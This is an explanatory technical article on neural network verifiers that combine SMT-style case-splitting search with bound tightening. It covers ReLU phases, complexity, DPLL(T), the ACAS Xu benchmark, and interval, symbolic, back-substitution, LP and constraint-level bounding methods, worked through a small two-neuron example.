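# Neural network verifiers that combine SMT-style search with bound tightening

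## What problem do these verifiers solve?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a rule about the outputs, and determines whether any input in the region makes the network break the rule. It covers every point in the region, whereas testing can only sample it, and returns either a specific input that breaks the rule or a verdict that none exists. Hybrid verifiers such as Planet, Marabou and NeuralSAT combine two older methods: exact case-by-case search, which comes from automated logic, and quickly computed bounds on the values that neurons can take.

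### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, then applies an activation function to that sum. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. A neuron's phase on a given input is active if its output equals its sum and inactive if its output is zero.

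A network small enough to work through by hand comes from Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced NeuralSAT. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- x3 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1

On the input x1 = −1, x2 = 2, for instance, x3 is 2.5, x4 is 0 and the output x5 is −3.5.

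The input region here is the box with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. A property has the form "if the input lies in this region, the output satisfies this condition". Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the two parts the precondition and the postcondition. The most studied kind of property is robustness. A robustness property might require that slightly changing the brightness of a given photograph of a dog never changes the label "dog". Properties of this sort cover only a small part of what people want from a network. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly, so there is no complete specification to verify against.

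Verifiers look for a violation of the property. A query consists of the network, the input region and the negation of the property. If the property for the small network is that x5 always stays below 0.05, the verifier checks whether x5 ≥ 0.05 is possible. (Duong and colleagues use x5 > 0.) SAT, short for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds. The field's annual competition follows the same convention. Its specification files describe counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that its file is unsatisfiable (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

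A verifier is sound if its definite answers are always right, and complete if it eventually gives a definite answer to every query. Soundness by itself is easy, because a tool that replies "unknown" to everything is sound. Being unsound is still worse than being incomplete, so in the competition a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150.

### Fixing the phases

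The bend in each ReLU makes a query hard. Fixing a neuron's phase removes its bend. If x4 is active, it equals x1 + x2 − 1, and this sum must be at least zero. If x4 is inactive, it equals 0, and the sum must be at most zero. A case split divides a query into two queries, one with a chosen neuron fixed as active and the other with it fixed as inactive. Splitting on both hidden neurons of the small network gives four cases, and in each of them the output is a linear expression in the inputs.

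| x3 | x4 | x5 becomes | Largest x5 in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3 | −0.5, at x1 = 1, x2 = 2 |
| active | inactive | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 2 | −1, for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = −1 |
| inactive | inactive | −1 | −1 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 − 2 | no input gives these phases |

The true maximum of x5 is therefore −0.5. No case reaches 0.05, and the answer is UNSAT.

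Each row of the table is a linear program, which is the problem of finding real numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, often while maximizing or minimizing a linear expression. All the constraints must hold together, and there is no way to write "either this or that". A linear program can therefore encode a ReLU whose phase is fixed, but not one whose phase is undecided.

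The simplex method is the classic algorithm for linear programs. It keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated limits one after another. In the first row of the table, simplex can start from x1 = x2 = 0, which makes x5 = −3, below the required 0.05. It raises x5 to 0.05 and adjusts x1 to compensate, which pushes x1 to about 2.03, over its limit of 1. It then lowers x1 to 1 and adjusts x2 to compensate, which pushes x2 to 3.1, over its limit of 2. Lowering x2 would require lowering x5 or raising x1, but both are already at their limits, so simplex returns "no solution" for this case. A step that swaps the roles of two variables in an equation is called a pivot, and large queries can need millions of pivots.

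### Why the general problem is hard

Two neurons gave four linear programs. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Any sensible method avoids most of these cases, but probably no method avoids exponential growth on every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a SAT answer always has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem with this property can be translated into this one. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

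The claim was right, but both halves of the proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the short evidence, without showing that whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too. Sälzer and Lange use the list of phases instead. Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the problem is a single linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. This also gives the missing limit on the length of a counterexample.

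The other half of the proof translates 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three conditions joined by "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute such a clause: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 when a, b and c are all 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction also has to force each of them to be 0 or 1. The component that Katz and colleagues built to do this accepted every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½, which equals zero only when a is 0 or 1. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time,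 so the hardness comes from having to determine the phases of many ReLUs.

A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer means that none of the cases contains a counterexample, and no one knows a form of evidence for this that is short for every network. If NP and coNP differ, as is widely conjectured, no such form exists.

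### SAT solving and DPLL(T)

The same kind of explosion occurs in SAT solving, the search for true/false values that satisfy a Boolean formula. The standard algorithm, DPLL (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), dates from the early 1960s. It guesses a value for a variable, derives every value that the guess forces, and goes back to change a guess when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also work out which guesses caused the contradiction and add a clause that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. This clause learning lets SAT solvers routinely handle large industrial formulas despite the exponential worst case.

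DPLL(T) extends the method to formulas about things other than true and false, such as real numbers. It is the architecture of SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, and the T stands for the theory being used. A Boolean search proposes cases, and a separate theory solver, which handles the arithmetic, checks whether each case is possible. For the small network, the Boolean variables are the phases of x3 and x4. Suppose the search proposes "x3 inactive, x4 active". The first phase requires x1 − x2 ≥ 2 and the second requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so together they require x1 ≥ 1.5, which is outside the input region. The theory solver rejects the case, and the search can then record the clause "x3 is active or x4 is inactive". A better theory solver would detect that x4 must be inactive as soon as the search makes x3 inactive. Reporting such a consequence is called theory propagation, and it saves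 the search a guess.

The hard part of verifying a network with SMT is solving the formula, not writing it. Albarghouthi gives an encoding that captures the network's behaviour exactly and whose size grows only linearly with the number of neurons and connections.

### ACAS Xu, the recurring benchmark

The general-purpose tools did badly on a set of networks that researchers have used ever since. The networks come from work on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), version Xa is meant as a drop-in replacement for the existing TCAS II, while version Xu is for unmanned aircraft and adds horizontal advisories to the vertical ones. Developers of Xu first stored its horizontal advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small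 networks that together need less than 3 MB.

The system that Katz and colleagues describe has one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers hold 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

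The networks came with ten properties. The third, for example, is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft at high speed. The corresponding query is whether any input in that region gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Reluplex, the forerunner of Marabou, is an SMT solver that Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks. It returned UNSAT for all 42 networks to which the property applies, in just under eight hours altogether.

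General-purpose solvers did far worse. Katz and colleagues gave them eight much simpler queries on two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three within about a second each and timed out on the other five. Its logs show that it timed out on exactly the queries where it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

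The networks are still used as a test set. ACAS Xu is among the benchmarks of the 2026 competition, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses the networks to measure how likely a violation is. They are prototypes, though, and some of the ten properties fail on them. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to the second property on 35 networks and to the eighth on the single network it concerns. They later judged the behaviour on the second property acceptable. Reluplex timed out on the seventh property and, for four networks, on the first. The properties it did prove do not guarantee that the networks give good advice. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compares five networks with their lookup tables state by state. The networks match the table's advice in only about 57 to 70 per cent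 of the states where that advice is to turn.

### Two traditions and a bargain

Reluplex and the general SMT solvers belong to the logical tradition, which Albarghouthi calls constraint-based verification. They represent each ReLU exactly, as one of two cases, and split on these cases until the query is settled. The other tradition, abstraction-based verification, computes outer bounds on the network's output and accepts some looseness in return for speed. On the small network, the crudest such calculation uses x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≤ 2 to get x5 ≤ 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. This bound is correct and takes almost no work to compute, but it is too loose to settle the query, since 1 is above 0.05. It is loose because no single input both minimizes x3 and maximizes x4.

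The two approaches now overlap, because numerical verifiers also split cases when their bounds are too loose, which can make them complete. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, combines GPU-accelerated bound propagation with branch and bound, a search that alternates between splitting a problem and bounding its parts. Numerical verifiers have not adopted the full machinery of SMT solvers, which includes learned clauses, theory propagation, and a formula language that can describe more than networks.

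Hybrid verifiers keep a logical search over phases and compute numerical bounds at each step, in the hope that the bounds rule out most cases before the search has to visit them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on proofs, expressiveness and speed. A proof is evidence for an UNSAT answer that a separate, simpler program can check. Proofs are needed because solvers can make rounding errors. Reluplex, for example, computes in floating point for speed, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Expressiveness matters because an SMT solver accepts arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not", and can mix arithmetic with theories of strings or machine integers. A hybrid that handles only boxes of inputs and simple output conditions loses much of that range. Speed is measured by how many queries a tool settles within a time limit,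 compared with verifiers that use a GPU and do not produce proofs.

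## How are bounds on neurons computed and tightened?

Bound tightening means deriving a narrower valid range for a neuron or an input from the known constraints. In a ReLU network, the most important ranges are those of the pre-activations, the weighted sums that neurons compute before applying ReLU. If the bounds show that a pre-activation can never be negative, the neuron is always in its active phase, and if it can never be positive, the neuron is always in its inactive phase. Such a neuron is called stable, and the search never has to split on it. If the range includes both negative and positive values, the neuron is undecided, and the verifier must either approximate it or split on it.

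In the running example, the two hidden neurons have pre-activations z3 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 and z4 = x1 + x2 − 1. With x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [−2, 2], the true maximum of x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1 is −0.5. Any method that proves an upper bound below 0.05 settles the query without splitting.

### Intervals

Interval propagation is the method that takes the least computation. Suppose a neuron computes z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, and each xj lies between lj and uj. Then z is largest when xj equals uj wherever the weight wj is positive and lj wherever it is negative. The opposite choices give the smallest z. ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which the next layer uses as an input range.

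In the example, z3 ranges from −0.5 at x1 = 1, x2 = −2 to 2.5 at x1 = −1, x2 = 2, and z4 ranges from −4 to 2. Both ranges straddle zero, so neither neuron is stable. The outputs x3 and x4 lie in [0, 2.5] and [0, 2], and x5 lies in [−3.5, 1]. The lower bound on x5 is exact, but the upper bound is as loose as the one from the crude calculation with x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≤ 2.

The calculation uses each weight once for the lower bound and once for the upper, so a pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice, or on the order of L·N² operations for L layers of N neurons. But at each layer it treats the preceding neurons as if they could vary independently, and the resulting errors accumulate with depth.

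### Linear expressions instead of numbers

Network-level tightening reduces this error by propagating linear expressions through the network layer by layer, so that the bounds still reflect how neurons depend on shared inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) describe two versions in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Their earlier verifier, ReluVal, keeps a lower and an upper expression in the network's inputs for each neuron. It leaves these expressions unchanged at a stable active neuron and sets them to zero at a stable inactive one. At an undecided neuron, it replaces them with the constants 0 and u. Both hidden neurons in the example are undecided, so ReluVal gives x5 ≤ 1, the same bound as interval arithmetic.

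Neurify, the successor, uses what Wang and colleagues call symbolic linear relaxation. It encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s·(z − l), with slope s = u/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line runs through the origin. For x3 the slope is 2.5/3 = 5/6, and for x4 it is 2/6 = 1/3. Since x3 enters x5 with a minus sign, an upper bound on x5 needs the lower line for x3 and the upper line for x4:

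x5 ≤ −(5/6)·z3 + (1/3)·(z4 + 4) − 1 = (3/4)·x1 − (1/12)·x2 − 5/6.

This expression is largest at x1 = 1, x2 = −2, where it equals 1/12, or about 0.083. That is a large improvement on 1, but still not below 0.05.

The gain comes partly from the smaller error at each neuron. The lines are never further than −l·u/(u − l) from the ReLU, which is 5/12 for x3 and 4/3 for x4. Replacing the upper expression with the number u can give an error as large as u, which is 2.5 for x3 and 2 for x4. Wang and colleagues found that the relaxation roughly halved the average width of the output ranges compared with interval arithmetic on three small networks that classify handwritten digits. On the smallest network, the average width fell from 112 to 52.

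Symbolic linear relaxation does not always give tighter bounds, though. The lower line for x4 falls to −4/3 at z4 = −4, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the symbolic range need not lie inside the range computed with plain numbers. A verifier can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end.

The computation time depends on the number of network inputs, d, because each neuron has one coefficient per input. A layer takes on the order of N²·d operations, which is fast for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but much slower for an image with 784 pixels.

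### Back-substitution

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced, and CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, are nearly the same method for ReLU networks. Both keep one linear lower and one linear upper bound per neuron, but they write each bound in terms of earlier neurons and work backwards. An upper bound on a neuron takes four steps:

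1. Write its pre-activation as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer.
2. Replace each of those neurons by its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Expand the pre-activations in those lines as sums over the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only network inputs remain, then insert their limits.

A lower bound swaps the two kinds of line. The precision comes from collecting terms, because that is where dependencies cancel. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose first hidden layer computes p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b), with a and b between −1 and 1. Intervals give p + q ≤ 4. The upper lines are p ≤ 0.5·(a + b) + 1 and q ≤ 0.5·(a − b) + 1. In their sum b cancels, leaving p + q ≤ a + 2 ≤ 3. (The true maximum is 2.)

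The same cancellation matters at the output. In that example, the property is that one output always exceeds another. The outputs' separate ranges, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap, so comparing them cannot prove the property. Treating the difference of the two outputs as an extra neuron and back-substituting it gives the range [1, 4], which proves the property because the difference is always positive.

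The upper line is the same as in symbolic linear relaxation. For the lower line, any λ·z with λ between 0 and 1 is valid, and DeepPoly and CROWN use whichever of λ = 0 and λ = 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This amounts to λ = 1 when u is greater than −l, and λ = 0 when it is less. For x3, slope 1 leaves an area of 0.75 and slope 0 leaves 3.75, so the rule gives slope 1. For x4 it gives slope 0, but the upper bound on x5 does not use that line. The result is

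x5 ≤ −z3 + (1/3)·(z4 + 4) − 1 = (5/6)·x1 − (1/6)·x2 − 1,

with a maximum of 1/6, again at x1 = 1, x2 = −2. This is worse than the 1/12 from the parallel lines.

The two rules minimise different quantities. For x3, slope 5/6 gives a smaller maximum gap than slope 1 (5/12 against 1/2) but a larger area. Neither rule depends on the query. On larger networks, the area rule seems to be the better default. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines, on a four-layer digit classifier and a seven-layer image classifier. The area rule certified robustness at distances 19 to 26 per cent larger but took roughly twice as long.

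The lower lines 0 and z are both valid, but only one is kept because, as Singh and colleagues explain, keeping both would make the number of expressions grow exponentially. If a sum contains p undecided neurons that each need a lower bound, two choices per neuron give 2ᵖ expressions after a single substitution.

When each bound is a single linear expression, computing the bounds takes polynomial time. In a network with L layers of N neurons, bounding one neuron takes on the order of L·N² operations. Bounding every neuron takes L²·N³, because the verifier must work back to the inputs separately for each layer. For six layers of 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, that formula gives about 4.5 million. Making the layers twenty times wider multiplies it by 8,000.

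### The triangle and the linear program

A linear program can use both lower lines at once. The LP relaxation replaces each undecided ReLU x = ReLU(z) with three inequalities, which Wang and colleagues credit to Ehlers, who wrote the Planet verifier:

- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z
- x ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of x against z, the linear constraints enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent line of the ReLU between l and u. The triangle's size depends on these bounds, so wide ranges make the relaxation loose. According to Wang and colleagues, Planet's ranges were often much too wide because they came from plain interval propagation.

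For the example, the linear program maximises x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1 over the input box, subject to x3 ≥ 0, x3 ≥ z3 and x4 ≤ (z4 + 4)/3, together with the remaining sides of the two triangles. Its maximum is 0, at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, x3 = 0, x4 = 1. Since 0 is below 0.05, the query is UNSAT and no split is needed. The network cannot produce this combination of values. On the input x1 = 1, x2 = −1, the pre-activation z4 is −1, so the network's x4 is 0 and its output is −1.

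LP-based tightening applies this to every neuron. It goes through the layers in order, solves two linear programs per neuron to minimise and maximise its pre-activation, and builds the next layer's triangles from the results. In the example, this cannot improve the bounds on z3 or z4, which are already exact because these neurons depend directly on the inputs. It helps in deeper layers, but one pass over an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons needs up to 600 linear programs. Zhang and colleagues tested a method of this kind on small networks and found it orders of magnitude slower than CROWN.

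### Choosing the slope for the query

Back-substitution can reach the LP's value if it uses a better slope. For a general slope λ under x3, the bound on x5 becomes

x5 ≤ (λ/2 + 1/3)·x1 + (1/3 − λ/2)·x2 − λ.

The coefficient of x1 is always positive, so the worst case has x1 = 1. The coefficient of x2 changes sign at λ = 2/3. Below that value the worst case has x2 = 2 and the bound is 1 − 1.5·λ. Above it the worst case has x2 = −2 and the bound is λ/2 − 1/3.

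| Slope under x3 | Where it comes from | Upper bound on x5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the discarded alternative in DeepPoly/CROWN | 1 |
| 2/3 | optimised for this bound | 0 |
| 5/6 | symbolic linear relaxation | 1/12 |
| 1 | DeepPoly/CROWN | 1/6 |

At λ = 2/3 the terms in x2 cancel, leaving x5 ≤ (2/3)·x1 − 2/3 ≤ 0, the same bound the LP gives. A verifier can find this slope without an LP solver. It starts at λ = 1, uses the derivative to determine that lowering λ lowers the bound, and takes small steps in that direction. α-CROWN, the α part of α,β-CROWN, does this by treating the slopes as adjustable parameters and improving them by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the optimisation at any time.

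The agreement with the LP is not a coincidence. Slope 0 gives x5 ≤ (1/3)·x1 + (1/3)·x2, and slope 1 gives x5 ≤ (5/6)·x1 − (1/6)·x2 − 1. Neither is strong enough alone, but one third of the first inequality plus two thirds of the second is the bound for slope 2/3. In general, one can multiply the constraints of a linear program by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to obtain a bound on its objective. Finding the multipliers that give the best bound is itself a linear program, called the dual, and LP duality says that the two have the same optimal value. Choosing a slope of 2/3 means giving x3 ≥ z3 a weight of 2/3 and x3 ≥ 0 a weight of 1/3. (Such multipliers can also serve as a proof.)

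Back-substitution with any valid slopes is therefore a way to pick multipliers, and as long as the pre-activation ranges stay the same, the resulting bound can never go below the LP's optimum. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepPoly's back-substitution as a greedy, approximate solution of linear programs. Slope optimisation can also adjust the slopes used to compute the ranges of earlier neurons, and narrower ranges give smaller triangles.

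### Limits of relaxing one neuron at a time

The LP's bound of 0 is 0.5 above the true maximum, so the LP relaxation with these ranges could not prove the property x5 < −0.1, which also holds. Back-substitution could not prove it either, whatever slopes it used. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues tested how much this looseness matters. They solved the relaxed problem exactly for ReLU networks trained on digits and small photographs, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers can prove and what attacks can break, and Salman and colleagues inferred that the whole class of methods faces a barrier.

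The barrier applies to the triangle relaxation, but not to every method that handles one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation of a single neuron and a fast propagation algorithm based on it, which outperformed the strongest possible algorithm within the barrier. In the running example, the triangle relates x4 only to the sum z4, but x4 can also be bounded using x2 directly. Since x1 is at most 1, x4 is at most max(0, x2), which is at most (x2 + 2)/2 on the range [−2, 2]. Using that line as the upper bound for x4 and slope 1 for x3 gives x5 ≤ 0.5·x1 − 1 ≤ −0.5, which is the true maximum.

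Relaxing each neuron separately still cannot prove facts that depend on how two neurons vary together. Suppose an input x between −1 and 1 feeds p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), so that p − q always equals x. Each neuron has only one input, so the triangle is already the tightest convex relaxation of either neuron alone. Yet at x = 0 the two triangles allow p = 0 and q = 0.5, and the best provable statement is p − q ≥ x − 0.5. To prove the exact relation, a verifier has to relax both neurons jointly or split. One split at x = 0 is enough because it fixes the phases of both neurons.

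### Tightening from single constraints

All the bounds on x5 so far were computed forwards from the inputs, without using the negated property, x5 ≥ 0.05. Constraint-level tightening uses one equation or activation constraint at a time, regardless of the layer structure. It works in any direction, so it can start from the negated property.

For equations, it reads ranges off the rows of the simplex tableau, the table of equations that the simplex method maintains. Each row expresses one variable as a weighted sum of others, and interval arithmetic on the right-hand side gives a range for the left-hand side. One pass over a row costs one multiplication per entry. For a constraint x = ReLU(z), the rules are:

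- x is at least 0 and at least z.
- Any upper limit on x is also an upper limit on z.
- If z has an upper limit above zero, x has the same one.
- If x is positive, the neuron is active and x = z.
- If z cannot be positive, x = 0.

On the example, these rules settle the query in six steps:

1. Rearranged, the output equation is x4 = x5 + x3 + 1. With x5 ≥ 0.05 and x3 ≥ 0, this gives x4 ≥ 1.05.
2. The same equation gives x3 = x4 − x5 − 1 ≤ 2 − 0.05 − 1 = 0.95.
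3. Since x4 is positive, the neuron is active, so z4 ≥ 1.05.
4. From x2 = z4 − x1 + 1 and x1 ≤ 1 follows x2 ≥ 1.05.
5. Then z3 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≥ −0.5 + 0.525 + 1 = 1.025.
6. So x3 ≥ 1.025, which contradicts x3 ≤ 0.95.

These elementary steps prove the query UNSAT without a split or a linear program. Among the four forward methods (intervals, symbolic linear relaxation, DeepPoly/CROWN and the LP), only the LP got below 0.05, and the steps do as well as the LP here. They can also do better. For the property x5 < −0.1, a first round ends with x3 between 0.95 and 1.1. A second round starts from x3 ≥ 0.95 and raises the lower bound on x4 to 1.85 and that on x3 to 1.425, which contradicts x3 ≤ 1.1. The triangle relaxation does not encode the fact used in step 3, that a neuron with a positive output is active, so it permits a positive x4 together with a negative z4.

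The available rows depend on the pivots that simplex has made. Suppose both neurons are known to be active. The original output row, with x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≤ 2, gives x5 ≤ 1. If pivots have replaced x3 and x4 with the inputs, the same equations yield the row x5 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which gives x5 ≤ −0.5, the exact maximum.

Constraint-level tightening is weak because it never combines constraints. Take two variables between 0 and 1 with x = y/2 and y = x. The only solution is x = y = 0, which an LP solver finds immediately. Constraint-level tightening halves the upper limits in every round, to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, but never reaches 0. Implementations have to stop at some point, and many fast rounds can still take a long time in total. Marabou propagates bounds repeatedly over all constraints before its search begins. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that this pass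 could become a bottleneck in the first version, and that a better data structure later made it about 60 times faster.

### Matrix products and pivots

Some of these methods suit a GPU, a processor that performs thousands of simple operations at once, better than others. Interval propagation suits it well because it consists of matrix products. The verifier splits a layer's weights into a positive matrix and a negative matrix, then multiplies each by the appropriate ends of the previous layer's ranges.

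Back-substitution has the same form. Müller and colleagues put the current expressions for all neurons in a layer into one matrix, with a row for each of these neurons and a column for each neuron in the earlier layer used in the expressions. A second matrix holds the earlier layer's expressions. Multiplying the two matrices performs one substitution step for every neuron in the layer. The choice between upper and lower lines depends only on the sign of each entry, so these choices can also be made in parallel. The layers must still be processed in order, because a neuron's lines depend on its range.

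Memory is the tighter limit, since a GPU has much less of it than an ordinary computer. Implementations with standard libraries ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly, a verifier by Müller and colleagues, targets image networks in which most neurons depend on only a small patch of the previous layer, so these matrices are mostly zeros. It tracks which earlier neurons each expression can contain and multiplies only those parts. In one example, an expression involves 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back. Skipping the other parts made networks of about a million neurons feasible.

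A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and in floating-point arithmetic the order affects how the result is rounded. GPUPoly therefore computes every coefficient as a small interval that covers all rounding modes and orders of addition. This keeps the bounds sound, but it means GPUPoly cannot use ready-made libraries for matrix multiplication.

Simplex pivots must run in sequence, because each one rewrites the tableau and the choice of the next depends on the result. LP-based tightening can solve the linear programs for different neurons of one layer on separate processor cores, but the pivots within each program are still sequential. Wu and colleagues list seven analyses in Marabou's network-level component. Interval propagation, symbolic bounds and DeepPoly/CROWN, which is the default, work without an LP solver, and the other four call one.

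## What does bound tightening do inside a search?

A hybrid verifier tightens bounds repeatedly during its search. Each case split fixes the phase of one more neuron, which can narrow the ranges of other neurons. A search state, meaning the phases fixed so far and the current bounds, therefore holds more information than the original query. In DPLL(T), the theory solver can use this information to close a state, fix further phases or choose the next split.

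Bound tightening saves the most work when it closes a state. In the running example, if the upper bound on x5 falls below 0.05, no input that fits the chosen phases is a counterexample. The search then drops the state and every way of extending it, which can be up to 2ᵏ cases if k neurons are still undecided.

Bounds may fix the phases of some neurons even when they do not rule out a search state. A neuron that is undecided in the original query can become stable once the search has fixed the phases of a few others. The theory solver passes its phase to the Boolean search through theory propagation, and the new phase may tighten more bounds and fix more phases.

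If undecided neurons remain, the verifier has to split on one of them. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), an ideal splitting rule minimises the total time spent on bounding, which the number of subproblems often approximates well. The verifier can use bounds to estimate this in advance. According to Duong and colleagues, NeuralSAT computes quick bounds on the network's output for a split on each undecided neuron, and prefers the neuron whose split brings the query closest to UNSAT.

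### The running example in two orders

In the running example, the pre-activations are z3 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 and z4 = x1 + x2 − 1, and the output is x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1. The query is whether x5 can reach 0.05. DeepPoly/CROWN gives x5 ≤ 1/6 at the start, which doesn't rule out 0.05, so a search that relies on this bound has to split. The table shows how fixing one more phase changes the bound.

| Fixed phase | DeepPoly/CROWN bound on x5 | True maximum | State |
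|---|---|---|---|
| x4 active | −0.5 | −0.5 | closed |
| x4 inactive | −0.5 | −1 | closed |
| x3 active | 1/6 | −0.5 | open |
| x3 inactive | 1 | −1 | open |

Splitting on x4 settles the query with two closed states. If x4 is active, it equals z4, and with x3 ≥ z3 the output is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which never exceeds −0.5. If x4 is inactive, it is 0, and the same line for x3 again gives −0.5. (The plain fact that x3 ≥ 0 gives −1, so a verifier that also keeps interval bounds gets the exact value.)

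Splitting on x3 first does not tighten the bound. The initial bound already used x3 ≥ z3, so fixing x3 as active, with x3 = z3, leaves the bound at 1/6. Fixing x3 as inactive raises it to 1. The output is then x4 − 1, and the upper line for x4 gives x5 ≤ (x1 + x2)/3, which is largest at x1 = 1, x2 = 2. But z3 is 1.5 at that input, so x3 is not inactive there. The bound is loose because DeepPoly/CROWN sets x3 = 0 without enforcing z3 ≤ 0.

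Further splitting does not fix this. With x3 inactive and x4 active, every phase is fixed and the output is x1 + x2 − 2, yet its bound over the full input box is still 1. No input produces these phases, but a method that only checks the output over the box cannot detect that. A complete verifier therefore has to use the conditions of its splits somewhere in the search.

Constraint-level tightening is one way to do it. The condition z3 ≤ 0 means x2 ≤ x1 − 2. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 is at most −1. Since x2 is at least −2, x1 is at least 0. On this smaller box, z4 is at most 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so theory propagation makes x4 inactive. Then x5 equals −1, and the state closes without another split.

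The other open state shows what this method lacks. When x3 is active, the condition is x2 ≥ x1 − 2, which removes a corner of the input box but leaves the range of each input unchanged. Constraint-level tightening of the inputs gains nothing from it. An LP keeps the condition as an inequality between the two inputs and lowers the bound from 1/6 to 0, which closes the state. Network-level tightening can do the same by adding the condition to its linear bound with a multiplier. Because z3 is never negative in this state, adding a third of it keeps the bound valid:

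x5 ≤ (5/6)·x1 − (1/6)·x2 − 1 + (1/3)·z3 = (2/3)·x1 − 2/3 ≤ 0.

Optimised multipliers of this kind are the β in α,β-CROWN.

Network-level tightening propagates the effects of a fixed phase forward to the output while keeping track of shared inputs. Constraint-level tightening propagates them backwards to the inputs, so the next network-level pass can start from a smaller box. It can also use the negated property. On this easy query, the six steps from x5 ≥ 0.05 in the previous section are enough to close even the initial state.

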